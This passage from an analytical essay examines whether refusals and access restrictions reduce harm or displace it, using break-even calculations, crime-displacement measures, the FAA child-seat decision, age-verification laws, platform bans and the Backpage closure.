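| 50% | 35% | 1.7 |
| 85% | 0% | 1.0 |

If few people switch to a substitute, a gate can still reduce total harm even when the substitute is much more harmful than the original. If everyone who doesn't get round the gate switches, it reduces total harm only if the substitute is safer than the original. Any harm to people who go without lowers the break-even ratio. In the 25% case, if each person who stops suffers a harm of 0.2, g is 0.12 and the ratio falls from 3.4 to about 2.9.

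Since h₀ is an average over everyone refused, it also depends on how strict the gate is. At Marta's clinic, 12 of the 25 patients who score 90 or more would have come to harm from the prescription, which is 48%. Among the 75 who score from 70 to 89 it is 24%, and among the 150 who score from 50 to 69 only 8%. Suppose that all three groups split between the fallbacks as in the invented example, and that every harm is equally serious. Multiplying each percentage by 3.4 gives the proportion of the dealer's customers who would have to come to harm before refusing that group backfired:

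| Score | Harmed if given the prescription | Break-even harm rate at the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 48% | 163% |
| 70 to 89 | 24% | 82% |
| 50 to 69 | 8% | 27% |

On these assumptions, refusing the top group always helps, because it would do more harm than good only if the dealer harmed more than 163% of his customers, which is impossible. But if he harms 40% of them, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 does more harm than good, even though refusing everyone above 70 was worthwhile and the gate can still reduce harm on average.

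This result assumes that the harms are equally serious. If the dealer's pills kill people and the prescription mostly makes them dependent, each harm from the dealer's pills should count for more, and even the top group could be better off with the prescription.

### Does crime move next door?

Criminologists have a similar problem. If the police or the council make one housing estate harder to burgle, burglars may simply go to the next one. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced a simple measure of this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from a target area A, where the scheme operates, a buffer area B, where crime might go, and a control area C, which shows what crime was doing anyway. With 0 for the period before the scheme and 1 for the period after,

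WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The bottom line measures how far crime fell in the target area relative to the control area, and the top line measures the change in the buffer in the same way. Suppose that burglaries fall from 200 to 135 in the target area, from 100 to 99 in the buffer and from 1,000 to 900 in the control area. The buffer looks unaffected. But burglary fell by a tenth in the control area, so without the scheme one would have expected 90 burglaries in the buffer and 180 in the target area. The buffer therefore had nine more than expected and the target area 45 fewer:

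WDQ = (0.11 − 0.10) / (0.15 − 0.20) = −0.2

About a fifth of the prevented burglaries seem to have moved next door. If the scheme reduced crime in the target area, the values read as follows:

| WDQ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The buffer improved more than the target area |
| 0 to 1 | The buffer improved too, but less |
| 0 to −1 | Some crime moved, but less than the scheme prevented |
| Below −1 | More crime appeared in the buffer than the scheme prevented |

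A value of −1 means the net effect is zero, provided the displaced crimes are no worse than the original ones. The WDQ only counts crimes, so it would understate the harm if burglars switched to a smaller number of armed robberies. If it measured harm instead, and a buffer captured all the harm displaced by the gate in the invented example, the gate would score −0.9 at a harm ratio of 3 and −1.15 at a ratio of 4.

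Positive values are common. *The geographical movement of a crime* (2003), also by Bowers and Johnson, reports on a series of British schemes to make homes harder to burgle. Where burglary fell, it was more likely to fall in the surrounding area too than to rise there. Criminologists call this a *diffusion of benefits*. Burglars may not know where a scheme ends, or may decide that an unfamiliar street isn't worth the trouble. Later reviews of many such projects found diffusion about as often as displacement.

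*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) examines five public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C., while they were demolished and rebuilt. Cahill drew two rings around each site, one out to 1,000 feet and another from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, to see how far any effect reached. The Washington results consistently pointed to a diffusion of benefits, while some Milwaukee results showed displacement. Cahill treats the quotient as descriptive because it can suggest that crime has moved but can't establish exactly how much.

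This evidence is a good reason not to assume that every refusal just moves the problem elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about gates that control something people need. A burglar who finds a new lock can stay home, but Marta needed oxycodone as much after the refusal as before. Kyle, who was banned from a social network, is more like the burglar. He may enjoy abusing people, but he may give up if the next network bores him.

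The method also needs a buffer, which has no obvious equivalent online. A chatbot developer who wants to know where refused users go has to guess which forums and rival chatbots to watch. Bowers and Johnson list several difficulties, including where a scheme's boundary lies, how long displacement lasts and how much the result depends on the choice of control area. If the burglars in the example had moved to the control area, C₁ would have risen, and both the target area and the buffer would have looked better than they were.

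### Child safety seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly on an adult's lap without a ticket. Requiring a safety seat would better protect the child in a plane crash, but the family would have to buy another ticket, and some families would drive instead, which is more dangerous per mile.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving for the rule to cause more deaths than it prevented. They started with 6.5 million boardings a year by children under two. At the average death rate for all passengers, 27.7 per 100 million boardings, about 1.8 of these children would die each year, 30% of them (0.54) in crashes with survivors. They assumed that in such crashes a child in a safety seat has 0.5 times the average passenger's risk,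 and a child on a lap has 2.5 times the seated child's risk, or 1.25 times the average. Safety seats would therefore prevent about 0.4 deaths a year (0.54 × (1.25 − 0.5)). Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 0.05 to 1.6.

Newman and colleagues assumed that each boarding a family gave up would add 300 miles of driving, and that parents travelling with small children drive at 0.3 times the average risk. On these figures, the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 5.4% of families switched to driving. The threshold rose to about 13% with 200 miles of driving per boarding, and fell to about 1% if the parents were only average drivers. They estimated the threshold at roughly 5% to 10% and thought it unlikely to exceed 15%.

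They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving, which was the point in dispute. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had predicted that about 20% would drive. The FAA estimated that the rule would save at most five children in ten years and cause a net increase of 82 deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought the estimates of diversion were too high and wanted the rule. So did a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which said that no data supported the worry about driving.

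The FAA decided against the rule in August 2005. In a press release quoted in Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft*, the agency explained that families forced to buy an extra ticket might drive instead. It continued to encourage safety seats and allowed parents to use more kinds of devices. Lap travel was still legal in September 2026, when Kaufman, in *Allow Carriers on Planes*, praised the decision as a rare example of considering all the consequences of a ban.

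The FAA repeated the calculation in its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011). It assumed that a third of affected families would drive instead of fly on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5% on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, about 14% of all families who fly with infants would switch to driving. This would cause 72 more deaths over ten years and save perhaps one child.

The assumed shares are weak evidence. The FAA argued that a third might be too low, because 95% of trips under 500 miles are by private vehicle. But parents who fly such a route today have already decided against driving, perhaps because they are in a hurry, so how most people travel is a poor guide to what these parents would do. The agency acknowledged that nobody had firmly established how much air fares affect the choice between flying and driving.

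The FAA's conclusion can hold even if its estimate of the share of families who would switch to driving is far off. If 14% of families switching means 72 deaths, about 0.2% switching, or one family in 500, means one death. Even if the rule saved four children a decade, as Newman and colleagues estimated, it would cause more deaths than it prevented once more than about 0.8% of families switched. These thresholds are lower than Newman and colleagues' 5.4%, mainly because the FAA assumed longer drives and a higher risk per mile. With the FAA's road figures, it doesn't matter whether 5% or 15% of families would switch, since both are far above the threshold, but it does matter with Newman and colleagues' figures.

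A cheaper seat would change the result. The FAA had modelled an option that let parents reserve the seat next to them for their child, free of charge, unless the flight was full. Newman and colleagues report that the agency found this far superior to a compulsory ticket. It gives many children a safety seat without giving their parents a reason to drive.

### Why the inputs are hard to measure

The people a gate refuses usually differ from the people it accepts, because the gate is meant to tell them apart. At a threshold of 70, Marta's clinic gives 900 of its 1,000 patients a prescription, and 20 of those 900, about 2%, come to harm. Suppose that 25 of the 100 refused patients also come to harm, but that 30 of the 100 would have if they had received the prescription. Refusing them then reduced the number harmed by five. Comparing the 25% rate among refused patients with the 2% rate among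 accepted patients would wrongly suggest that refusal increased harm.

The same problem affects the harm ratio. An unlicensed lender's customers may fare badly partly because the people who go there are desperate and would have struggled with any loan. Isolating the lender's effect would require knowing how the same borrowers would have fared at a bank.

The gatekeeper's records can also miss displaced harm that occurs late, as Paz points out. A clinic that follows refused patients for three months will miss an overdose in the fourth. Gatekeepers can lack even basic facts about the gate. When the FAA defended its decision in 2011, it had no data on how many families with children under two used safety seats on planes, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2011).

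People's answers about what they would do after a refusal may be unreliable. Newman and colleagues considered asking parents about the ticket rule but doubted that it would work, because parents might not do what they said and their answers would probably depend on how the survey described the benefits of a safety seat. People also have reason to hide some fallbacks, such as buying drugs or borrowing a sister's prescription.

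Natural experiments can help, because in them chance or an administrative rule, rather than people's own circumstances, determines who gets access. A threshold creates a natural experiment if, for example, the clinic refuses patients who score 70 but not those who score 69, since the two groups are almost the same. Suppose that 6% of patients just below the line overdose within a year, and 8% of those just above it. If nothing else changes at 70, the refusal policy causes two extra overdoses per 100 patients near the line. If a fifth of the patients just above the line are accepted because a doctor writes a justification, the clinic refuses only 80 in 100, so the effect is 2.5 extra overdoses per 100 refusals.

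This method measures the net effect on patients without anyone having to find out how many went to a dealer or how dangerous the dealer was. But the result applies only to patients near the cutoff, and those who score 95 may respond quite differently. The method also fails if staff adjust the scores of patients they want to help.

Researchers can also use a gradual rollout to estimate displaced harm. If one region starts using the software in January and a similar one in July, they can compare how overdoses change in each during the first half of the year. The later region serves as the control area, as in the WDQ, and has the same weakness, because refused patients might travel there. Both methods need outcome data from hospitals or death registers as well as from the clinic, which is easier to arrange before launch.

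### Adding up harms to different people

A net effect can hide who gains and who loses. The seat rule would protect infants on planes, but the extra driving would kill parents, older children and people in other vehicles as well as infants. In an editorial published with Newman and colleagues' study, Bishai (2003) contrasted air tragedies with "an even greater number of predictable car crashes". When a baby on a parent's lap dies in a plane crash, the death makes the news and people can see how a rule might have saved the child, but nobody can show that a ticket price caused a particular car crash.

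Counting each death equally deals with that bias, but many comparisons are harder. Road travel causes about 80 serious injuries for every death, so counting only deaths understates the harm of diversion, and including injuries means deciding how many of them are as bad as one death. If a ban on Kyle spares one stranger a month of abuse but exposes two others to a week of it, someone has to decide which outcome is worse. A gatekeeper can at least publish the harms to each group alongside the total, so that people who disagree with its weights can apply their own.

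Even perfect data may not reveal how many people a refusal saved and how many it hurt. Suppose an experiment shows that 30 in 100 patients come to harm with the prescription and 25 in 100 without it. For every 100 patients, refusal may have saved five and hurt nobody, or it may have saved 30 and hurt 25 others who would have been fine. No experiment can settle which, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the prescription. Both cases have a net effect of five fewer people harmed, but the difference would matter a great deal to a clinic that thinks it especially wrong to injure a patient who would otherwise have been well.

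### The choice of baseline

The formula compares refusal with access, but that is only one possible comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, starts from the most widely accepted philosophical definition, the *counterfactual comparative account*. It compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. The paper replaces "had not acted" with a more general comparison to a chosen default action or policy. If u is how well the person fares and u* is how well they would have fared under the default, then

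harm = u* − u, when u* is greater than u

and when u is greater, the difference is a benefit.

In Marta's case, the size of the harm depends heavily on the default. Her year, with the refusal and the overdose, might score 20 on an invented scale from 0 to 100. If the clinic had continued her old prescription, her year would have scored 70, so by that default the refusal harmed her by 50. If the clinic had given her tablets for the three weeks of the review and then tapered the dose, her year would have scored 60, so the harm is 40. If the default is a clinic that takes no opioid patients, she would have ended up at the same dealer, so the harm is zero.

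A clinic deciding whether to keep its software should use what it would do without the software as the default. Doctors would probably decide case by case rather than prescribe to everyone, and would refuse some of the same patients the software refuses. The net effect therefore depends only on the patients whom the software and the doctors would treat differently. If the doctors were already turning away the riskiest patients, a vendor that compares its product with unrestricted prescribing will make it look more protective than it is.

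The account also has trouble when two systems each block access to the same thing. Suppose Marta's insurer also used software that would have refused to pay for the tablets, and she could no longer afford them herself. By the simple comparison, the clinic's refusal did her no harm, because she could not have got the tablets even with a prescription. The insurer's refusal did her no harm either, because its approval would have been useless without a prescription.

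*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a family of definitions that treat causation separately. An event harms someone if it causes a state of affairs and that state is a harm for the person. One can then ask whether the two refusals together caused Marta to go without, even if neither alone made the difference. *Counterfactual harm* also traces the account's counterintuitive results to familiar puzzles about causation, and argues that a formal causal analysis can resolve them. In practice, somebody has to work out what would have happened if neither system had refused, because if the clinic and the insurer each test only their own software, both will find that it did Marta no harm.

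## Age checks, account bans and closed websites

After Marta's clinic refused her, it couldn't see where she went, but researchers can sometimes track where people go online. Software on a volunteer's computer can log the next site they visit, and anyone can read what a banned user posts on another public forum. Studies of age checks, bans and website closures therefore provide some of the best evidence on where people go after a refusal. There is much less evidence on how much harm they encounter there.

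### How software estimates age from a face

A website that has to keep children out can ask visitors their age, check an identity document, or infer age from how someone uses an account. It can also ask for a selfie, from which a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the visitor's age. The site then compares the estimate with a threshold.

Almost anyone with a camera can use photo-based age estimation, but *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) shows that it is unreliable for people near the age threshold. When the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 33 systems on visa photographs, the best ones were off by 2.7 years on average. On sharper phone pictures, a system from the British company Yoti was off by about one year for 18-year-olds.

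Even an average error of one year causes many mistakes. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a scorecard for one such system, defines the false positive rate FPR(x, y) as the proportion of x-year-olds whom the software estimates to be at least y. In an Australian trial, Yoti's FPR(17, 18) was 25%, so a threshold of 18 would let through a quarter of 17-year-olds. It would also turn away more than half of 18-year-olds.

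Most operators respond by adding a buffer. They accept a selfie only from people who look at least, say, 21 or 25, and ask everyone else for better proof. This works well against children. In May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the best system in NIST's test with a threshold of 25 wrongly passed only 1.7% of underage people. But most young adults also fail the selfie check, by design, and have to provide better proof.

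That failure is a nuisance for an adult with a passport, but it is more serious for people who have no second way to prove their age. Many countries don't routinely issue identity documents to teenagers, so a 16-year-old who is entitled to an account may be unable to prove their age. Someone who covers her face for religious reasons may be unable to use either a selfie or a photo ID. The software also tends to be more accurate for people with lighter skin, and in NIST's tests it usually made larger errors for women than for men.

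Teenagers who fail can try again and may pass, because the estimated age changes with the hairstyle, the glasses and even the video frame. If each attempt gave a 17-year-old an independent 25% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). The real figure is lower, since a 17-year-old who looks 14 will keep failing. If someone passed on the third attempt, the site's log would show two children refused and one adult admitted, when all three were the same person. To stop repeat attempts, the company would have to keep records of people who failed, many of them children. A cruder trick also worked on Discord, a chat platform, where one person passed the age check by holding a video game character up to the camera.

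### What happened when Pornhub blocked whole states

Since 2023, 25 U.S. states have passed laws that require pornography websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone, including adults, in nearly all of those states. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, belong to a Czech company and kept operating as before. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check providers on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, but compliance was low among sites that describe themselves as mainly adult.

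A Pornhub user in one of these states could stop, move to another site, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measures how much browsing time went to each of these options. It uses a panel of about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners let the research company Comscore log their browsing from 2022 to 2024. Comscore takes a device's location from its owner's details, so a Texan who connects through a VPN in Colorado still counts as a Texan.

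The analysis covers the 15 states where restrictions began by November 2024. For each state, Brown and colleagues compared weekly minutes on adult sites, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it, with minutes in the same weeks in states that had no block yet. The gradual rollout made this comparison, known as difference-in-differences, possible. Before the blocks, time on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups.

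Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about half were never behind a gate at all:

| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 | Share of the 50 restricted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on sites that never restricted access | 50 | |
| Stayed on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 20% |
| Ended | 10 | 20% |

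The unrounded split is 49, 31, 10 and 10. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, so looking only at Pornhub would have made the laws seem far more effective than they were.

Brown and colleagues didn't observe VPNs directly. They counted any remaining time on restricted sites as circumvention, which could include people reading Pornhub's blocking notice or passing an age check on another site. They argue that neither accounts for much. Time on the notice, for example, should have shrunk as people learned about the block, but the remaining time on Pornhub didn't. The panel is a bigger limitation, because it misses private browsing and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, although people watch most pornography on phones. The split is therefore a good estimate for the panel but a rougher one for the country.

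### How bad would the other sites have to be?

The net-effect formula applies to the 50 restricted hours. Let an hour on a restricted site do a harm of 1, whether or not the viewer uses a VPN, and let r be the harm ratio of the sites that ignored the law. If people who stopped came to no harm, then

net effect = 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × r + 0.2 × 0) = 0.4 − 0.2r

If the other sites are as harmful per hour as Pornhub, the gate cuts harm by 20% over the restricted hours, or 10% over all 100 hours. If they are twice as harmful, the gate doesn't change total harm. If they are three times as harmful, it increases harm over the restricted hours by 20%.

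VPNs may be harmful, though. Ford (2025) points out in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* that some free VPNs carry malware or leak data. If using a VPN made each hour 10% more harmful, the break-even ratio would fall from 2 to 1.7.

Blocking VPNs wouldn't necessarily help. If the 30 hours of VPN use ended, the gate would look much better. If they all moved to sites that ignore the law, the diversion share would rise from 20% to 80%, and the gate would do more harm than good once those sites were more than 1.25 times as harmful as the sites that comply. Enforcing the law against every large site would leave users fewer sites to switch to, and states such as Florida have since sued XVideos and XNXX.

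Nobody has measured r. Almost all of the diverted time went to XVideos and XNXX, and Brown and colleagues detected no shift towards obscure sites outside the top 25, which is some evidence against the worst fears. But Pornhub had removed all its unverified videos a few years earlier, after a newspaper article about child abuse material. It seems plausible that r is somewhat above 1, but we would need evidence about what people see on each site to claim that it is 2.

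The calculation also assumes that an hour on Pornhub does an adult some harm. People who think it harmless will say that the age check prevented no harm to adults, and that the ten hours of viewing that ended were lawful entertainment they lost. Brown and colleagues take no position on this.

### The evidence on minors

Legislators passed these laws to protect children, but Comscore doesn't track children's devices, so Brown and colleagues tried two indirect tests of the effect on children, with conflicting results. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like the younger group. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, as it would if children had been using the family computer and then gave up.

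Neither test is strong, because an 18-year-old can pay for a VPN with a bank card, and households with children differ from other households in many ways. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive, which seems right.

Whether an age check reduces harm also depends on which minors it is meant to protect. Biometric Update's *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* argues that such laws often aim to stop young children from stumbling on explicit material, and that a 17-year-old who goes looking for it is a lesser concern. A nine-year-old who lands on a blocked page by accident will probably close it. If 90% of such children gave up, 5% got round the block and 5% went to other sites, those sites would have to be 19 times as harmful as the blocked one before the age check did more harm than good. For a 17-year-old who behaves like the adults in the panel,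 the figure is still 2. But a child can also stumble on a site that ignored the law, and those sites had half of the viewing time.

Ford compares the gain to minors with the loss to adults. He estimates that there are about 25 adult viewers for each viewer aged 13 to 17. If a law deters both groups at the same rate, it does good overall only if keeping one minor away is worth more than 25 times what one adult loses. Many parents would accept that exchange. Ford thinks teenagers are especially good at using VPNs, so he doubts that the law passes the test, but he also says that there is no evidence on how circumvention varies by age.

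### Inferring behaviour from searches

Researchers without browsing data have used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state relative to its own peak. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) combined these data with synthetic control. They used states without a law to construct an artificial comparison state whose searches followed the same trend as the adopting states' searches before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the law.

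After three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the comparison, searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for "VPN" were 23.6% higher. Before the law, Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos. For every 300 Pornhub searches and 100 XVideos searches before the law, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. On these figures, about a third of the lost searches moved to XVideos.

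Louisiana is an exception, which Lang and colleagues discuss in their 2025 preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* Pornhub stayed open there and used a check that revealed only whether a visitor was over 18. Searches for Pornhub fell about as much as elsewhere, but the rise in VPN searches faded quickly. People who can get in legally with little loss of privacy may have less reason to hide where they are. One state isn't enough to establish that, and many Louisianans evidently disliked even this less intrusive check.

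Critics have good reasons to distrust searches as a measure of porn use. Google Trends locates people by internet address, so a Texan using a VPN doesn't appear in the Texas figures, and the fall in searches for Pornhub looks larger than it was. National traffic counts have a similar flaw. *No, UK porn use was not halved by age verification* made this objection when media reported that visits to leading porn sites from the United Kingdom had fallen by up to 47%. It was published by AVPA, the trade association for companies that sell age checks.

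Lang and colleagues checked their data against website traffic and found correlations of 0.81 for XVideos and 0.84 for Pornhub. But they used worldwide traffic totals, which count VPN users no matter where they appear to be, so the check couldn't detect errors in location.

Ford repeated part of the analysis and found that VPN searches jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and stayed high for about 20 weeks. The later decline doesn't show that people gave up their VPNs, because someone who has installed one no longer needs to search for it. The search data also don't show anyone's age, and Biometric Update called it "at best, a stretch" to infer from them that minors were using VPNs to get round the laws.

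The search data and the browsing data show every change going in the same direction, but the sizes differ. The browsing data are stronger evidence because they record time on each site and VPNs don't distort them.

### Australia's under-16 social media ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days early insights* (2026), from eSafety, the regulator that enforces the law, compares surveys taken just before the ban with surveys from March and April 2026. According to Internet Retailing, the sample was 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents.

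eSafety reports that the share of children with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% after the ban. The share using social media at all fell much less, from 86% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. If every child with an account also used social media, about 34% were using it without their own account before the ban, and about 39% afterwards. Some children seem to have lost their accounts but kept watching, either logged out or on someone else's account.

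Children who borrow an adult's account may be worse off in one respect, because they can lose protections that platforms attach to a teenager's own account, such as limits on who can send messages or what the feed recommends. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) adds that most children were using social media as often as before, while their parents knew less about it. Nobody has shown that these children came to more harm, but a count of closed accounts would not reveal a side effect like the drop in parental awareness.

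So many children kept their accounts mainly because nobody had stopped them. About half of the children who kept accounts told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet checked their age. Others had accounts that listed them as 16 or older, or had passed a check that misjudged their age. Only small proportions reported using workarounds.

A YouGov poll of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 seems to contradict this. According to Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia's minimum age law*, 85% still used social media every day, and most had got round the checks by lying about their age. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because a child who lied about their birthday when opening an account years ago may not think of it as a way round the ban. Parents may also help. In research that Rescorla and colleagues cite, 34% of Australian parents and carers said they were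 willing to help a child evade the age limit.

A study of 408 adolescents, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, also found that social media use continued. Neither it nor the official survey reported a significant change in the use of AI chatbots, which children might turn to instead for company or advice, although some chatbots now have age limits too. This is only weak evidence that a stricter ban would not push children towards chatbots, because four in five children are still on social media and few of them need a substitute.

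The ban covers the whole country, so no region can serve as a control. The children were also about four months older at the second survey, which would normally increase their use a little. The ban may therefore have reduced use by slightly more than five percentage points.

### Banning a community from a platform

Unlike an age check, which excludes people because of their age, an account ban is a response to something a person did, and it is usually meant to prevent harm to others.

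In 2015, Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, closed r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues used more than 100 million posts and comments to trace what the members did next. They compiled and hand-checked a list of hateful terms typical of the two forums, and compared the members with similar users of other forums. More of the members' accounts than expected became inactive. Members who kept posting on Reddit cut their use of the listed terms by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become noticeably more hateful.

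This is a strong result for Reddit itself. The other forums served as the buffer area in a displacement study, and the problem didn't spread into them. New slang missed by the word list is unlikely to explain a fall of 80% on its own. But the design couldn't cover the rest of the internet. Some members left for Voat, a rival with far looser rules, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledged that Reddit might have made these users someone else's problem.

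A larger wave of bans had a smaller average effect. Reddit closed about 2,000 forums in 2020, and Lorenzo Cima and colleagues followed about 17,000 affected users in *The Great Ban* (2024). About 15.6% left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, as scored by software that rates how rude or hostile a comment is. But for about 5% of users, toxicity rose by more than 70%. The average doesn't show these users, though they may matter most to the people they abuse.

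### Fewer users, or more extreme ones?

Some communities build their own website after a ban. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two that did: r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of a sex life. The researchers compared more than seven million posts from before and after the moves. Both communities had fewer active users, posts and newcomers after moving. The former members of r/The_Donald also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation on their new site.

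A community that shrinks after a ban can still become more dangerous. Suppose that a forum has 10,000 members who each write ten posts a week, and that 5% of the posts, or 5,000 a week, are abusive. After a ban, 4,000 members move to a new site, where each writes 15 posts a week and 7.5% of the posts, or 4,500 a week, are abusive. A post on the new site is 50% more likely to be abusive, but the total number of abusive posts has fallen by 10%, provided that the 6,000 members who stayed behind post no abuse. The ban therefore helped a little if the worry is ordinary abuse, but the total is the wrong measure if the worry is that a few members will talk each other into violence.

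The average can also rise without anybody changing, because if the milder members don't move, those who do will look more extreme as a group. To find out whether a ban changes people, researchers have to follow individuals. Shiza Ali and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), tracking people who lost accounts on Twitter or Reddit and then used Gab, a platform with very permissive rules. These users became more active and more toxic on Gab, but their potential audience was smaller. Gab's rules may explain some of the change, since the same person will often write things there that Twitter would have deleted.

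The smaller audience matters more for some harms than for others. Kyle, who sent a stranger abuse, can't easily harass her from a network she doesn't use, however angry the ban has made him. A false rumour also does less damage when fewer people read it. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 165 bans of 101 well-known figures. A year later, the bans had cut Google searches for them by an estimated 63% and visits to their Wikipedia pages by 43%. Fame depends partly on being easy to come across, and a ban from a large platform takes that away. But the remaining fans could become more devoted even as public attention falls.

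### When a whole platform disappears

Parler was a social network popular with the American far right. After the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting it, and it was offline for several weeks. In *Deplatforming Did Not Decrease Parler Users' Activity on Fringe Social Media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used browsing panels with 112,705 participants to see where its users went. Like the Comscore data, these panels record each person's visits across sites.

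Other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, grew. The researchers compared active Parler users with similar people in a difference-in-differences analysis. Losing Parler raised the chance that a user would visit another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 points on phones. Users' overall activity on fringe networks, including Parler, didn't fall.

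Parler's users seem to have replaced it almost completely, whereas many members of r/fatpeoplehate stopped or changed their behaviour. A likely reason is that the Reddit users still had the rest of Reddit, with its other interests and its moderators, while Parler's users had already chosen a fringe network and could move to several similar ones. The Parler study measured visits, not what people wrote or did afterwards, so it shows that closing Parler failed to reduce fringe activity but not whether its users became more extreme. It also can't show what would have happened if Gab and Rumble had gone offline in the same week.

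### Closing the sites where sex workers advertised

Until 2018, Backpage was the dominant website for sex advertisements in the United States. Some sex workers placed their own advertisements there, while other advertisements were for victims of trafficking, including children. A U.S. Senate investigation found in 2017 that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. Closing the site therefore had a serious purpose, because it might prevent grave harm.

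Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018. Five days later, President Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA, which made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution and exposed websites to more lawsuits over trafficking. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had closed its entire personals section in March, after Congress passed the bill. People looking for an ordinary date lost access too, because the company judged that no part of the section was worth the legal risk.

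Prosecutors had brought only one case for the new crime in almost three years, according to *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021), a report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Prosecutors already had racketeering and money laundering laws that worked, and had used such laws against Backpage. FOSTA-SESTA's main effect so far may have come from websites closing services in advance, which prosecution records would not show.

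*Erased* (2020), a report by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf for the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, presents a survey of sex workers about what followed. Among 98 people who answered online, about 72% said that their finances had become less stable, and about 34% reported more violence from clients. The closures could plausibly have led to more violence, because a sex worker who advertises online can ask a new client for references or check his name against a list of dangerous men, and one who has lost half her income can't afford to turn many clients away. But people who had suffered from the closures had more reason to answer, and the survey had no comparison group and can't separate the law's effects from those of the seizure of Backpage in the same week.

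The best-known statistical evidence comes from the opening, rather than the closure, of Craigslist's "erotic services" section, which launched in different American cities at different times between 2002 and 2010. The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp compared cities before and after the launch in *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (2019), and estimated that the section reduced the number of women murdered by 10% to 17%. They suggested that it let sex workers leave the street and screen their clients.

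The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is hard to accept. Devon Brewer and colleagues estimated in 2006 that sex workers made up 2.7% of women murdered in the United States between 1982 and 2000. If that is right, a website that prevented every murder of a sex worker would have reduced the number of women murdered by 2.7%. Police files often don't record that a victim sold sex, so the true share is probably higher. But unless Craigslist also protected many other women, the share would have to be at least 10%, and the site would have to have prevented nearly all of those deaths, to explain the effect.

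Craigslist may also have increased the amount of sex work. In *The Digital Sin City* (2019), Jason Chan, Probal Mojumder and Anindya Ghose estimated that its arrival in an area raised the number of prostitution cases by about 17.6%. Both findings could be true if more people sold sex but each faced less risk. If the amount of sex work rose by 17.6%, the risk per encounter would have had to fall by more than about 15% (1 − 1/1.176) for total violence to fall. However, arrest figures are a poor measure of the amount of sex work, because advertisements also make sex workers easier for the police to find.

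Even a solid result about the effect of opening a site wouldn't show the effect of closing one. By 2018, sex workers had regular clients, phones and private lists of dangerous men, which might have reduced the harm from the closures. But they had also built their livelihoods around online advertising, and many had never worked any other way. The Craigslist studies and the surveys give reasons to expect more violence after the closures, but neither establishes how much there was.

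The Government Accountability Office found that the market survived. Buyers and sellers spread across many websites, some of which moved abroad, where American investigators have more trouble getting evidence. Backpage had profited from trafficking, but its advertisements had also given the police names, photographs and telephone numbers. According to a 2019 FBI document that the auditors cite, the bureau became significantly less able to find trafficking victims and the people exploiting them after the site closed.

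## Automated decisions about welfare benefits

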